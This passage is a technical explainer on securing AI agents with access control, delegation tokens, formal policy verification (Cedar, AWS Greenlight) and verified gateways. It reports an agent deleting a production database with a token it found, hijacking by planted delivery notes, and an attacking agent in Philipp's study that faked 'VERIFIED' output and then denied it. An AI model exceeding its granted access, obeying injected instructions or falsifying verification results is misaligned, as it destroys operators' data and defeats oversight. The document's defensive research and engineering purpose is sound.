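Checking each part separately would probably have missed the combined access. Railway's API processed an authenticated request as it would have for an ordinary deployment script, and a developer's machine has good reason to connect to the company's hosting provider.

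The combined search works only if its input facts are correct. Someone would have had to scan the machine for tokens, including in files unrelated to the task. If an engineer had recorded the token's purpose, editing domains, instead of its permissions, the search would have found no path, and its result would have wrongly shown the production data to be safe. The permissions therefore have to come from the service that accepts the token.

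Railway's dashboard delayed deletions by 48 hours, but its API deleted data immediately. The API would therefore have violated a requirement that nobody can destroy production data immediately, even though the dashboard would have met it. Railway has since added the same delay to the API, which protects customers even when an agent finds an overly permissive token.

### Acting for a user

PocketOS's agent came across its authority by accident. In delegation, a user deliberately passes authority to an agent, and the basic requirement is that an agent acting for a user may do only what that user may do. For an agent `a`, a user `u` and every request `r`:

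```
allow(a, u, r) implies allow_user(u, r)
```

The simplest way to guarantee this is to require both permissions:

```
allow(a, u, r) = allow_agent(a, r) and allow_user(u, r)
```

Suppose a trainee who isn't allowed to issue refunds asks the support agent for one. If the gateway checks only the agent's permissions, the trainee gets the refund, which security researchers call a confused deputy problem. If the gateway also checks the trainee's permissions, it refuses the request. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) lists other limits a delegation can carry, such as an expiry date, a maximum number of times agents may pass it on, or approval by several people.

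The decision point needs the user's identity to apply this formula. Red Hat's *Zero Trust for autonomous agentic AI systems* (2026) recommends that agents pass on this identity using OAuth's token exchange standard. An agent presents its token to the identity provider and requests a new one for a particular service, with narrower scopes and a shorter lifetime. The new token keeps the user as its subject and records the agent in its `act` field, which shows the service that the agent is acting on the user's behalf.

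Suppose Dana, an employee, asks the support agent to settle a complaint. Her login gives the support agent a token that lets it read orders, issue refunds and send email. The support agent passes the refund to a refund agent, which first asks a fraud agent to check the order. Before each call, the calling agent exchanges its token for a new one, and every token names Dana as the subject.

| Who requests the token | Where it is valid | Scopes | Actors on record |
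|---|---|---|---|
| Support agent | Refund agent | Read, refund | Support agent |
| Refund agent | Fraud agent | Read | Refund agent, support agent |
| Fraud agent | Order database | Read | Fraud agent, refund agent, support agent |

If a planted delivery note hijacks the fraud agent, the attacker gets a token that can read orders but not issue refunds, provided the refund agent requested a narrow scope. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) points out that token exchange records the chain of agents but has no built-in calculation that narrows authority at each step. A careless or hijacked refund agent could also request the refund scope, and only the identity provider's settings would stop it.

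The chain also ends wherever a tool accepts a shared key, because the tool then can't tell that the call is for Dana. Many tools don't require even a shared key. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (Wei and Xiong, 2026) cites a survey of 7,973 live MCP servers, about 41% of which offered tools without any authentication. The paper also describes how restrictions are lost between systems. For example, an agent told to send one summary to Alice receives a credential for sending mail, and the mail service checks only that the credential is valid.

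### Narrowing authority at every step

Muruaga's design moves the narrowing from the agents to the infrastructure. Each agent has a scope with four parts: the resources it may use (R), the types of action it may take (A), the classes of data it may handle (D), and the pairs of actions that must not occur in the same session (X). When one agent delegates to another, the infrastructure combines the first agent's scope with the one that the second agent's role allows:

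```
S1 ⊓ S2 = (R1 ∩ R2, A1 ∩ A2, D1 ∩ D2, X1 ∪ X2)

scope(agent i) = scope(agent i-1) ⊓ role(agent i)
```

The intersections (∩) keep only what both scopes permit, and the union (∪) keeps every prohibition from either. By induction, no agent in the chain can have more authority than the user at its start.

Muruaga proves a similar result for damage. Each resource has a score for the harm its misuse could cause, and the delegation chain has a budget for the total. If each agent inherits the amount of the budget already used, the set of resources an agent can still affect never grows along the chain. The theorem covers a single chain, so agents working in parallel also need a shared total. In Wei and Xiong's example, two agents that are each allowed one purchase will make two purchases.

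The forbidden pairs address access gained by combining permissions, such as reading a confidential file and then sending an external email. Muruaga proves that the pairs prevent every prohibited outcome if each outcome requires at least one listed pair, the list doesn't change during the session, and the gateway checks simultaneous calls one at a time. On 544 data-theft cases from the InjecAgent benchmark, a complete list blocked every attack, but this nearly restates the theorem. A more informative result is that removing a single pair let 39.9% of the attacks through.

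The rule about pairs of actions doesn't help when one permitted action is harmful by itself, and 60.4% of InjecAgent's direct attacks still succeeded. An attacker can also evade the rule by spreading the two actions over separate sessions. The rule can interfere with ordinary work too. On AgentDojo, another benchmark, agents using Muruaga's complete system completed 8.6 percentage points fewer tasks when a simulated person could approve high-impact actions, and 13.9 points fewer without that person.

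### Withdrawing a delegation

Revocation is harder when several agents delegate to the same one. Suppose the support agent and a billing agent both authorise a translation agent, which in turn authorises a glossary agent. If the support agent withdraws its delegation, the translation agent should keep working for billing. Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, define exactly who should lose authority. If `G` is the graph of delegations, `reach(G)` is the set of agents connected to a trusted starting point, and `e` is the withdrawn edge, the answer is:

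```
reach(G) \ reach(G without e)
```

The backslash means "except those in". An agent loses its authority only if every path to it used the withdrawn edge, so no agent in this example loses it. A system that revokes everything below the edge would wrongly cut off both the translation agent and the glossary agent. A system that searches only its own company's records is more dangerous, because it can miss an agent at another company whose authority depended entirely on the edge.

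The effect of withdrawing several delegations at once must be calculated jointly. If only support or only billing withdraws, no agent is affected because the other path remains, but if both withdraw, both downstream agents lose their connection. In random graphs, Liu and colleagues found that combining the effects calculated separately for each withdrawal missed at least one affected agent in about 21% of the sampled cases.

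The calculation took about two milliseconds for 2,000 agents. It took almost half a second to check the signatures that prove the result, but a service does this only when a revocation arrives, not at every tool call. The definition assumes that any one path is enough, so it doesn't fit a rule that requires two managers to approve. The definition also suits a change of plan better than a break-in. If someone has hijacked the translation agent, the company should revoke that agent outright, even if others still trust it. VERA relies on other software to deliver revocations, and a service will continue to accept the old authority until it receives the revocation.

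### Why no algorithm can check every system

All these calculations use a known graph, but agents that can create other agents and give them rights will change the graph as they work. Verification must then determine whether any sequence of steps could give a right to a user or agent that shouldn't have it. *Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) proved that no algorithm can do this for every system.

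Their model is a table with a row for each subject, such as a user or program, and a column for each object, such as a file. Subjects also count as objects. Each cell lists the subject's rights to that object. Commands change the table. Each one tests whether certain rights are present and, if so, adds or deletes rights, or creates or destroys subjects and objects. For example, a command might let the owner of a file give someone else the right to read it. A right leaks if some sequence of commands puts it in a cell that didn't contain it before.

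The proof shows that such a table can imitate any Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape. Each cell of the tape becomes a subject that owns the next one. The symbol in the cell becomes a right that the subject has to itself, and so does the machine's current state, `q`, at the cell where the machine is reading:

```
subject:            s1   owns   s2    owns   s3   owns   s4
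rights to itself:   W           X, q         Y           Z, end
```

Suppose that when the machine reads X in state q, it writes Y, changes to state p and moves left. The matching command deletes `X` and `q` from s2's rights to itself, adds `Y` there, and gives s1 the right `p`. If the machine moves past the end of the tape, a command creates another subject. The right representing the machine's final state therefore leaks exactly when the machine reaches that state. No algorithm can determine whether an arbitrary Turing machine reaches its final state, so none can determine whether an arbitrary right leaks.

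*The Foundational Work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited* (Tripunitara and Li, 2006) proves that the safety question, whether a subject can ever gain a right to an object, remains undecidable even for a named subject, object and right, such as one agent's right to read one database. No algorithm can therefore answer the question for every system, but an engineer may still be able to prove that a particular system is safe.

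Restricting the commands can make the safety question decidable. Harrison and colleagues showed that it is decidable if each command performs only one operation, since no command can then create a subject and give it rights in the same step. They considered such systems unrealistic. Tripunitara and Li later corrected the proof, which had wrongly ignored deletions. The question is also decidable if commands can't create anything, although the algorithm may be very slow. The take-grant model instead fixes a small set of rules for passing on rights, and its safety question can be decided in linear time.

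*Safety Analysis in the NGAC Model* (Tan, Davies and colleagues, 2025) studies a modern standard that defines access as a path through a graph of users, attributes and resources. With a finite set of possible users and resources and one operation per command, safety is decidable but coNP-complete. A leak is easy to confirm once found, but proving that there is none can take exponential time. Companies use mutually exclusive attributes, such as "prepares payments" and "authorises payments", to prevent fraud, but these attributes bring the paper's algorithm close to its worst case.

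Policies that depend on an agent's history can also be too expressive to check automatically. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) proves that if such a policy has two counters that it can increase, decrease and test for zero, no algorithm can always decide whether the policy ever forbids anything. The question is decidable for a class of policies whose counters only increase, and this class can express spending caps.

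The most useful restriction on delegation is the one in Muruaga's design, where the infrastructure narrows authority at every step. An agent that can start sub-agents and give them rights can perform the main operations that the 1976 proof relies on. But under this restriction, no sub-agent can receive a right that the user lacks, so a company can rule out leaks to sub-agents by checking the user's own rights, however many agents there are. The restriction covers only authority that agents receive by delegation, so it would not have covered the token that PocketOS's agent found, which nobody had delegated.

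## Drafting formal policies from plain-language rules

All the checks so far start from rules written in a formal language, which most companies don't have. In CBINEWS's *AWS推出Greenlight* (2026), the analyst Frank Dickson says that most company policy is in folders, in the heads of a few veteran employees, and in exceptions that nobody recorded. Someone has to turn this material into a formal policy before a solver can check it. Increasingly, a language model writes the first draft. A type checker and a solver then test the draft, the model corrects the errors they find, and a person approves the result.

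### How AgentCore drafts a rule

AgentCore is AWS's service for running AI agents. Its Policy feature, which dates from late 2025, puts Cedar rules on the gateway between agents and their tools, and the gateway then blocks every call that no rule permits. Administrators can write the Cedar themselves or describe in English which tools an agent may call and under what conditions. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* explains how the service processes an English description:

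1. A language model translates the description into Cedar.
2. A generator builds a schema from the MCP descriptions of the agent's tools, and Cedar's validator checks the draft against it.
3. Cedar Analysis turns each rule into a formula and looks for rules that allow everything, deny everything or contain impossible conditions.
4. The errors from both checks guide the corrections to the draft.

Suppose the administrator writes "gold and platinum customers may have refunds of up to $1,000". A model that takes the "and" literally might produce this rule, shown here in simplified form:

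```
permit ProcessRefund
when tier = "Gold" and tier = "Platinum" and amount <= 1000
```

No customer has both tiers, so the rule never matches. AWS gives almost the same example and notes that people as well as models make this mistake. The solver proves that the condition is impossible, and the model gets another try. The model should change the first "and" to "or". But it could also delete the platinum condition, and the new rule would pass every check while denying refunds to all platinum customers. The loop stops when the checks find no more errors, even if the draft is still wrong.

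The same sentence can go wrong in several other ways, and the automatic checks catch only some of them:

| Mistake in the draft | What the checks find |
|---|---|
| The customer must be both gold and platinum | The rule can never match |
| The rule reads `refundTotal`, but the tool's argument is `refundAmount` | The schema has no such argument |
| The amount must be at most $1,000 or above $1,000, for any customer | The rule allows every refund |
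| The rule covers gold customers only | Nothing |
| The limit is $10,000 | Nothing |
| The rule reads the tier from the tool call, not from the customer's login | Nothing, if the tool has such an argument |

The last mistake, trusting a value that the model controls, is easy to overlook. In AgentCore, a customer's tier can come from the login token, which the model can't alter, but the model itself supplies the arguments of a tool call. If the refund tool had an argument called `manager_approved`, a draft policy could rely on it, and a hijacked agent would only have to set it to true. The type checker would still accept the policy because the argument is a yes-or-no value, as expected, and the solver would correctly prove that every large refund the policy permits has `manager_approved` set to true.

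When an administrator attaches policies to a gateway, AgentCore analyses them together and rejects the set if it finds a logical error. In one of AWS's examples, a permit rule lets gold customers have refunds under $100, but a forbid rule blocks refunds under $500 for gold and platinum customers, so the permit has no effect. The solver can prove this, but not which rule is wrong. Someone who knows the business would immediately suspect the forbid rule, because it blocks small refunds but not large ones. Its author may have typed "less than" instead of "more than".

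Overly strict drafts can also be hard to notice in operation. Before an agent sees its list of tools, AgentCore removes those that the policy would always deny. This protects the company, since a model is unlikely to call a tool that isn't on its list. But if the draft omits a permit the agent needs, the tool disappears from the list, and the log will probably contain no blocked call to reveal the mistake.

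### AWS Greenlight

On 1 December 2026 AWS released a preview of Greenlight, which extends this loop to a company's existing documents and to sequences of calls. *AWS creates gateway to 'trust' AI agents* (Mzekandaba, 2026) reports that AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, argued for it by saying that an agent with an error rate of 0.1% has only about a 35% chance of success over 1,000 repetitions. (If the errors are independent, the exact figure is 0.999^1000, or about 37%.) This is a good reason to use a gateway if the errors are forbidden calls, because the gateway can stop every one of them. It doesn't help with other errors, such as a permitted refund to the wrong customer.

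A developer starts Greenlight by typing `govern my agent` in a coding tool such as Claude Code, Codex or AWS's Kiro. *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the next steps. Greenlight denies access to all tools and network destinations by default, and the team decides which connections to open. The team also chooses the material a language model uses to draft the rules. This material can include written procedures, security standards, business data, runbooks (step-by-step instructions for operations staff) and logs of the agent's past tool calls.

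The logs are the riskiest of these sources. If the support agent has obeyed a planted delivery note, the model may write a rule that permits such refunds. To guard against this, the team can label every rule that is based only on a log and ask someone in the business to confirm it.

Greenlight then searches the draft for rules that conflict and for paths to resources outside the agent's approved access. According to CBINEWS, it checks every sequence of tool calls the agent could make. For the support agent, reading a customer's order and sending an email are both routine, but together they can send the customer's address to a stranger. AgentCore's Cedar rules can't describe such a combination, but according to InfoQ, AgentCore now also accepts Dogwood rules.

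Before the team accepts a change, Greenlight shows which scenarios and recorded calls the new rules would block. Suppose the company wants to lower the limit for unapproved refunds from $200 to $100. A proof can establish that no unapproved refund above $100 gets through, but not how much work the change will disrupt. If the recorded calls include 400 refunds between $100 and $200 from last month, managers will have to approve about 400 more refunds a month, and the company may prefer a different limit.

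If a policy change only widens access, the list of calls blocked during replay will be empty, even if the change allows access to every frozen order. Comparing the old and new policies with a solver is the better test for such changes. Replay is also only a rough forecast, because an agent whose call fails will try something else and might never have made the later calls in the record.

Once the team has approved the policies, Greenlight deploys them to AgentCore's gateway or to Strands Box, an open-source sandbox for agents. Both enforce the rules outside the program that runs the model, so the agent can't change them. Dickson points out that this kind of enforcement isn't new, since AgentCore's Policy feature already worked this way and Microsoft released an open-source toolkit for the purpose in April. Dickson does consider it a real advance that Greenlight examines the rules themselves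 before they reach an agent.

After deployment, the team can supply records of the agent's recent activity, and Greenlight proposes updated rules for approval. AWS expects the agent to need less human help as the rules improve. Better rules may well have that effect, but the agent could also need less help because the team keeps approving small extensions of access. The company deploying the agent can prevent this gradual expansion by comparing each update with a fixed boundary as well as with the previous policy.

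Greenlight has had little real-world use so far. Delta Air Lines plans to use it to verify that its agents follow the airline's policies, and several consulting and software companies are trying it out or building it into their products. AWS plans to add support for multi-agent systems. Shashi Bellamkonda, an analyst at Info-Tech, told CBINEWS that it will take time to see how well Greenlight works with messy workflows in practice, and that AWS has published no terms for moving the policies to another vendor.

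### What a Greenlight result assumes

Some claims around the launch were too strong. In *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance*, Millward (2026) quotes an AWS director as saying that Greenlight provides "100 percent enforcement instead of the 99.9 percent enforcement". This reasonably describes a gateway that applies a written rule to every call it receives, but the written rule may differ from what the company wanted. In *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control*, Wheatley (2026) reports AWS as saying that a policy proved in one scenario can be trusted in any other, so companies need to test each rule only once. The solver actually covers all the scenarios in its formula together rather than generalising from one, and the team has to run it again whenever the rules or the tools change.

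According to Dickson in CBINEWS, AWS's documentation is more careful and lists the assumptions behind each kind of result, including how the analysis rounds numbers. Four of these assumptions matter for the support agent.

The analysis assumes that tools accurately report what they did. If an identity check wrongly returns "verified", a rule that requires verification will let the agent proceed, and the proof will still be correct. Greenlight also can't determine who is a manager unless a rule or a tool call supplies that fact.

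A rule matches only the exact terms it contains. If a rule forbids refunds on orders with the status "frozen" and one regional office writes "on hold", the rule misses that office's orders. Omitting a term from a forbid rule allows access that should be blocked, and probably nobody will complain. In a permit rule, the same omission only blocks legitimate work, and somebody will soon complain about it.

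The permission check covers only the gateway and runtime that the team names, and doesn't rule out that the agent can reach another gateway. PocketOS's agent deleted a database with a token it had found. Such a check would not have covered that deletion if the agent had sent its request directly to the hosting provider.

Finally, the team should count inconclusive checks as failed. Dickson recommends treating every result of the form "verified, provided that..." as a list of things the customer still has to check.

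Bellamkonda asked what happens when an agent attempts something that no rule covers. If the team never approved the tool or network destination, the default is to deny. The answer is less obvious when an agent uses an approved tool with unusual arguments, such as a refund in a foreign currency when all the rules assume dollars. If the limit is written as "at most 200" with no currency, the gateway would allow a refund of 200 Kuwaiti dinars, which is worth more than $600.

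### How often the model gets it right

AWS writes that its feedback loop "significantly improves" the accuracy of AgentCore's drafts, but gives no figure. It advertises "up to 99% verification accuracy" for a related product, Automated Reasoning checks, which tests a chatbot's answers against rules drawn from a document such as a company's HR policy.

This number measures how well the product verifies answers, not how accurately it drafts policies. AWS's *Automated Reasoning policy refinement in Amazon Bedrock* restricts it to unambiguous translations from natural language into logic. Ambiguous sentences are the main difficulty in drafting, so the number can't show how well a model would handle a refund procedure. AWS also acknowledges, in *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026), that the results depend on how well someone has defined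 the policy.

Even 99% accuracy per rule would not be enough for a large policy. If a model had a 99% chance of translating each rule correctly, and errors were independent, a policy of 100 rules would have a 0.99^100, or about 37%, chance of being error-free. Garman's argument about agents therefore applies equally to the model that writes their rules. A wrong rule is arguably worse than a wrong step, because the gateway will apply it to every call until somebody notices.

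A useful test would compare drafts with reference policies written by experts, using the solver's method for comparing old and new policies. Comparing the text would work poorly, since replacing "less than" with "at most" changes a single symbol and can still admit a forbidden request, while two correct policies may look nothing alike. The solver would separate drafts that add access from drafts that remove it, and a company should care more about how many add access than about an overall score. Until AWS publishes such figures, a company would do well to run the test on a sample of its own rules.

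### One sentence, two formulas

Suppose the support company's handbook contains the sentence "managers may approve large refunds". A model could reasonably translate it in two ways, taking "large" to mean above $200:

```
A(r) = action = issue_refund and amount > 200 and approved
B(r) = action = issue_refund and amount > 200 and requester_is_manager
```

Under A, the agent may issue a large refund for anyone in support once a manager has recorded an approval. Under B, it may issue one when the person giving the instruction is a manager, on the assumption that a manager's request counts as approval. Both formulas pass all the automatic checks because they fit the schema and neither is empty or allows everything.

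A solver can find a request on which they differ by searching for `A(r) != B(r)`. It might return a refund of $201 that a manager requests and for which there is no recorded approval. A denies this refund and B allows it. If the engineer excludes such cases and searches again, the solver returns the opposite one, in which an ordinary employee requests the refund and a manager's approval is on record. The author of the handbook doesn't need to read either formula to answer two questions about these refunds, and the answers determine the rule:

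| A manager asks, with no approval on record | An employee asks, with a manager's approval on record | Correct rule |
|---|---|---|
| Deny | Allow | A |
| Allow | Deny | B |
| Allow | Allow | A or B |
| Deny | Deny | A and B |

The bottom row is how a company would write a rule that a manager must request the refund and a second manager must approve it, although the record would also have to show that they are different people. Neither translation included this rule, so the questions can lead to a policy that the model never proposed.

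### Can anyone be sure of the translation?

The main objection to this approach is that nobody can ever be sure that a translation from informal English into logic is correct. André Platzer, a computer scientist at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, raised it in IEEE Spectrum's report *AWS Greenlight Uses Formal Logic to Constrain AI Agents*. A proof of correctness would have to compare the formula with a precise statement of what the author meant, and an author who had such a statement would have nothing to translate. Dickson makes a similar point about Greenlight, whose mathematics can show that a rulebook is consistent but not that it is the right one.

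Software verification has the same problem. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a company that sells verification, argue in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that AI has made proofs so much easier to produce that the bottleneck is now the specification. In their example, an Anthropic engineer had Claude Opus 5.5 translate the company's software kit for building agents into formal logic, which led to 16 sets of fixes for real bugs. Writing something down formally forces people and models to make their assumptions explicit, which is valuable even if nobody can prove the translation correct.

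The objection rules out certainty, but a company can still reduce the number of mistakes. Comparing two translations, as with the managers' sentence, is probably the best method. The company asks two models for independent drafts, and the solver searches for a request that one draft allows and the other denies. If it finds one, the sentence is ambiguous or one of the drafts is wrong, and a person can decide how that request should be handled. But the method finds only disagreements. A and B are both permit rules, so neither would stop another rule from allowing large refunds without any manager, as P3 originally did. If the author meant that *only* managers may approve large refunds but left out the word "only", the policy also needs a forbid rule. If both models omitted that rule, the comparison would not reveal the mistake.

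Test requests can catch this kind of shared mistake because they come from the author's knowledge of the business, not from the plain-language sentence. An author who expects the gateway to refuse a $5,000 refund without approval can write that down as a test. AWS lets customers write such tests in plain language for its Automated Reasoning checks. When a test fails, the software diagnoses the failure and proposes a change to the formal rules, which a person must approve. The change might make the test pass without correcting the rule, for instance by forbidding only unapproved refunds of exactly $5,000. Hiding some tests from the model would help, as would asking the solver to find another large unapproved refund that the rules still allow.

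Checks for empty rules take little effort and are worth running on every draft, but they address very little of Platzer's objection. They caught the gold-and-platinum mistake only because it happened to produce a contradiction.

People make translation mistakes too, and engineers have been turning vague procedures into access rules for decades without any proof that they understood the procedures. Using a model increases the volume of translation. LoanLogics, which sells mortgage-audit technology, wants to use Greenlight to check that its agents follow the thousands of policies that lenders receive from government agencies, investors and banks. Few companies could afford to translate that many by hand, so a drafting model is most useful at this volume, but a person approving its drafts is also least likely to catch a mistake.

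AWS's *Automated Reasoning policies now include references to the source document* (2026) describes a feature that makes review easier by showing each generated rule beside the passage it came from, so a mortgage specialist can compare the two without searching through the document. Dickson suggests giving every rule a named owner, as companies do for firewall rules, and running new rules in a mode that only logs what they would have blocked. Dickson would also keep a person in charge of any action that can't be undone until there is some reason to trust the rules. For the refund agent, that means a manager should review the first large payments under a new rule before the money is sent, even if the rule has passed the solver's checks.

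## What must be trusted between the proof and the enforced decision

Suppose the company has repaired P3, and the solver has proved that the policy allows no refund above $200 without a manager's approval. A planted delivery note then leads the support agent to request $5,000. The proof is about a formula, so blocking this payment also depends on other parts of the system. The formula must mean the same as the policy, and the solver's answer must be correct. The gateway must run that policy and obey it, the agent must have no other way to pay, and the record of approvals must be true. Everything that must be correct for the proof to hold in the running system is called the trusted base.

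### From the policy to the formula

If a translation drops a condition from a rule, the solver will still return a definite answer, but about a different policy. To guard against this, Cedar's developers also modeled the language as a Lean program that specifies what each expression means and how the rules combine. Cutler and colleagues used Lean to prove properties of this model, including that requests are denied by default, that forbid rules take priority, and that every evaluation finishes.

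The Cedar that companies run is a separate program, written in Rust. Its developers compare the two programs by differential random testing. They generate random policies, requests and data, run both programs on them, and investigate any disagreement. This covers far more cases than people could write by hand, but a bug that appears only when a sum exceeds 64 bits will go unnoticed unless the generator produces such a sum.

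SymCert, Torlak's framework, extends the Lean proofs to the translation that the solver relies on. The main theorem is that the formula and Cedar's evaluator agree on every input. Its proof has two halves. In simplified form, where `e` is an expression from a policy:

```
interpretability:  fill_in(compile(e, unknowns), values) = compile(e, values)
reducibility:      compile(e, values) = evaluate(e, values)

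so:                fill_in(compile(e, unknowns), values) = evaluate(e, values)
```

If the amount in the condition `amount <= 200` is unknown, the compiler produces a formula, and substituting 150 makes it true. If the amount is given as 150, the compiler produces "true" directly, as does Cedar's evaluator. Because this agreement holds for every expression and value, the solver analyzes the policy that the Lean model describes.

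Torlak first tried to prove the whole theorem at once in Dafny, another language for verified programs. The attempt took about 8,000 lines, covered only part of Cedar, and was fragile and hard to reuse. In Lean, once the two halves are proved, the final step takes four lines.

Further theorems cover the combination of permit and forbid rules, and the hierarchy of groups. The hierarchy needs special treatment because a solver's answer assigns groups to infinitely many possible items, and may contain loops among items that the policy never refers to. SymCert keeps the solver's groups for the items that matter, removes all other items from their groups, and turns the result into an ordinary request with a finite set of data. Torlak proved that this repair doesn't change the policy's decision. For an analysis that checks whether a policy denies everything, the final theorems are:

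```
sound:     if the analysis reports "proved", the policy denies every request
complete:  if it returns a counterexample, the policy allows that request
```

Both theorems assume that the solver is correct and that the data is well formed, meaning the hierarchy has no loops and every item the policy or the data refers to is present. A gateway could easily leave out a required item. If a forbid rule reads the customer's record and the gateway sends the order without that record, the rule produces an error, Cedar skips the rule, and a permit rule may then allow a refund that the proof had ruled out.

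The models took 158 hours to write, and the 21,747 lines of proof took 505 hours. The work uncovered subtle bugs in how the compiler simplified formulas and passed on errors. Later additions took much less time. Five analyses from an AWS service, such as inclusion and equivalence, took less than an hour to write and seven hours to prove. A developer new to Lean added support for dates and durations in eight days. This much work is practical for a language that many companies share, but a single company would probably not do as much for its own policy language.

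AWS runs a Rust version of these analyses in production and checks it against the Lean version in daily random tests. The theorems are about the Lean version, so customers rely only on testing for assurance that the Rust version behaves the same way. Zelkova, which checks AWS's own access policies, has no machine-checked proof that its translation is correct, although Torlak believes the same approach would work there.

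### Checking the solver's answer

A counterexample is easy to check, because anyone can run the request through the policy. When a solver returns "unsatisfiable", there is nothing to run, yet this is the answer that lets a policy go into force. A certificate solves this problem by recording the solver's reasoning in steps that a much simpler program can check. For the repaired refund policy, it might look like this:

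```
Given:
 1  P1 or P2 or P3            some permit rule must match
 2  not P1 or amount <= 200   P1 covers only small refunds
 3  not P2 or approved        P2 requires approval
 4  not P3 or not refund      the repaired P3 excludes refunds
 5  refund                    the request is a refund
 6  amount > 200              it is large
 7  not approved              nobody approved it

Certificate:
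 8  not (amount <= 200)       from 6, by arithmetic
 9  not P1                    from 2 and 8
10  not P2                    from 3 and 7
11  not P3                    from 4 and 5
12  contradiction             from 1, 9, 10 and 11
```

The solver may have tried millions of combinations before it found these steps, but the checker only has to confirm that each line follows from the lines it cites. Such a checker can be small enough to verify. F1 doesn't appear in the certificate, so the property would hold even if the company never froze an order.

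*Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) applies the zero-trust principle to verification tools by accepting a solver's answer only with a certificate. AI agents, mostly running Claude Opus 5.5, wrote all the code and proofs. They extended the solver Z3 to produce certificates and built two checkers, each proved sound in a different verification system. A person reviewed the specifications, but nobody reviewed the code.

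The test used 3,726 solver queries from the verification of 20 Rust packages, including the checkers' own code. Both checkers accepted 3,710 of the certificates, and a separate verified tool for bit-vectors certified the other 16. Checking took about as long as the original verification, 1,345 seconds compared with 1,405. Because the packages came from the same project, certifying every query shows that the method works on the code it was built for but doesn't predict how well it would work on other code.

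The bugs Philipp found are a good argument for certificates. Five solvers, including Z3, returned "unsatisfiable" for problems that have a solution. Z3 did so when asked for a set that contains 0, has no members outside {0, 1, 2, 3}, and has four members when combined with itself. The set {0, 1, 2, 3} is a solution. In a policy check, such an error would hide a violation. Three existing proof checkers were also faulty. One accepted a false proof because it read the number −010 as −8, treating the leading zero as a sign of base 8, as some programming languages do.

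A solver can also produce a valid certificate for the wrong problem. Sundance, a new solver, ignored the commands that withdraw earlier assumptions, and then correctly proved a contradiction in a different problem from the one it was given. A checker therefore has to read the original query instead of relying on the solver's copy.

The main obstacle for access policies is that Philipp's SMT checkers don't support strings or finite sets. Cedar's translation uses both, so the checkers can't yet certify a Cedar result. Until a checker can, a company could require two solvers to agree before it accepts a proof. Agreement is weaker evidence than a certificate because two solvers can share a bug. For instance, Boolector and Bitwuzla misread the same construct in the standard input language.

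Philipp also planted defects to see whether the project's safeguards would catch them. The checkers rejected every false certificate, but the surrounding tools had six gaps. In the most serious case, an attacking agent changed the function that prints the result so that it printed "VERIFIED" for a rejected proof under a particular setting. The agent reported that it had created nothing. Philipp closed the gaps, but policy checks can have the same weakness. If a deployment script reads the solver's result from a file that the agent can write to, the agent can write "proved" there itself.

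### A gateway that assumes nothing about the model

Once the policy is in force, the gateway must apply it correctly. Gateways are ordinary software, and a mistake in how they handle retries, timeouts or special cases could send a payment without a policy decision. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) proposes proving that the code between the model and the outside world is correct for any model.

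The proof represents the AI as a procedure with no body that may return any action of the permitted type. For a refund tool, that means refunds of any amount on any order, in any sequence. The verifier has to show that the surrounding software stays within the policy whatever the AI returns, so the result doesn't depend on how capable the model is or whether an attacker controls it.

The theorem compares two state machines that receive the same actions. The model machine is a short description of safe behaviour, and the implementation machine describes what the software does. On each action, a machine moves to a new state and produces an event, such as "refund paid" or "request refused". The proof needs four conditions:

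- **Safe model:** the model machine obeys its policy for every possible sequence of actions.
- **R1, matching start:** the two machines start in matching states.
- **R2, matching steps:** whenever the implementation takes a step from a state that matches the model's, the model can take a step on the same action that produces a matching event and leads to a matching state.
- **R3, matching policies:** if the model's step obeys the model's policy, the matching step of the implementation obeys the implementation's policy.

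Together, R1, R2 and R3 imply that every step of the implementation obeys its policy, whichever actions the AI chooses. The proof is by induction. R1 establishes that the initial states match, R2 extends the match one step at a time, and R3 carries the safety of each step over to the implementation.

Suppose the refund gateway resends a payment after a timeout without going through the decision point. A manager may have withdrawn the approval in the meantime, so the implementation can produce "refund paid" where the model can only produce "request refused". R2 therefore fails, and the verifier rejects the proof. An ordinary test would find the mistake only if it covered an approval being withdrawn during a timeout.

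Moon and Varshney verified PocketFlow, a small framework in which developers build agents as graphs of steps. They used Dafny, which checks the proofs and then translates the verified code into Python. The policy lets the agent read files only inside its workspace, call only listed tools, and take only a limited number of steps. Language models wrote the specifications and proofs for two example agents in four runs, each using 1.6 to 3.4 million tokens. Dafny accepted every final proof, taking 1.2 to 2.5 seconds for each path through the graph. When Moon and Varshney fed the resulting Python both permitted and forbidden actions, it recorded only permitted events.

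One accepted specification was nearly empty. The second example agent had effects that the prepared template had no field for. When the language model could see the agent's code, it left the template's existing field unused, so the safety condition applied to an empty list and was trivially true. The proof still passed all three quality checks. A company using this method should also ask the verifier for an example of a permitted event, to confirm that the condition applies to at least one event.

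PocketFlow's interface has only four kinds of action, so the result shows that the method works on a small case. Larger frameworks need more proof cases, but the type of action matters more than the number of actions. If one permitted action is "run any shell command", the proof establishes only that the agent ran a shell command. Tether, whose policy engine has proofs in Lean, addresses this by observing what each command does in a sandbox.

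### Every other route to the payment system

Moon and Varshney's theorem covers effects that pass through the modelled interface. To extend it to the deployed system, they assume "effect exclusivity", which means that the agent has no other way to affect the outside world. The older name for this condition in access control is complete mediation. Without it, an agent could bypass even a perfect gateway, for example by using a stray token like the one PocketOS's agent found.

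No theorem about the gateway can establish complete mediation, because the other routes lie outside the gateway. A company can rule out many of them by configuration. It can run the agent in a sandbox whose only network connection leads to the gateway, and have the payment service accept only the gateway's credential. The graph search for combined access can then check the arrangement. The engineer removes the gateway from the graph and searches for any remaining path from the agent to the payment service:

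```
can_open(agent, payment_service)   in the graph without the gateway
```

If there is no such path, every route in the graph passes through the gateway. This result depends on the graph being complete and the sandbox being secure. Moon and Varshney note that engineers audit production sandboxes but don't formally verify them. They cite Copy Fail, a Linux kernel flaw that let programs gain extra privileges and went unnoticed for almost ten years. They recommend using a sandbox and a verified gateway together, since a bug in one doesn't necessarily defeat the other.

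### When the rule is right and the data is wrong

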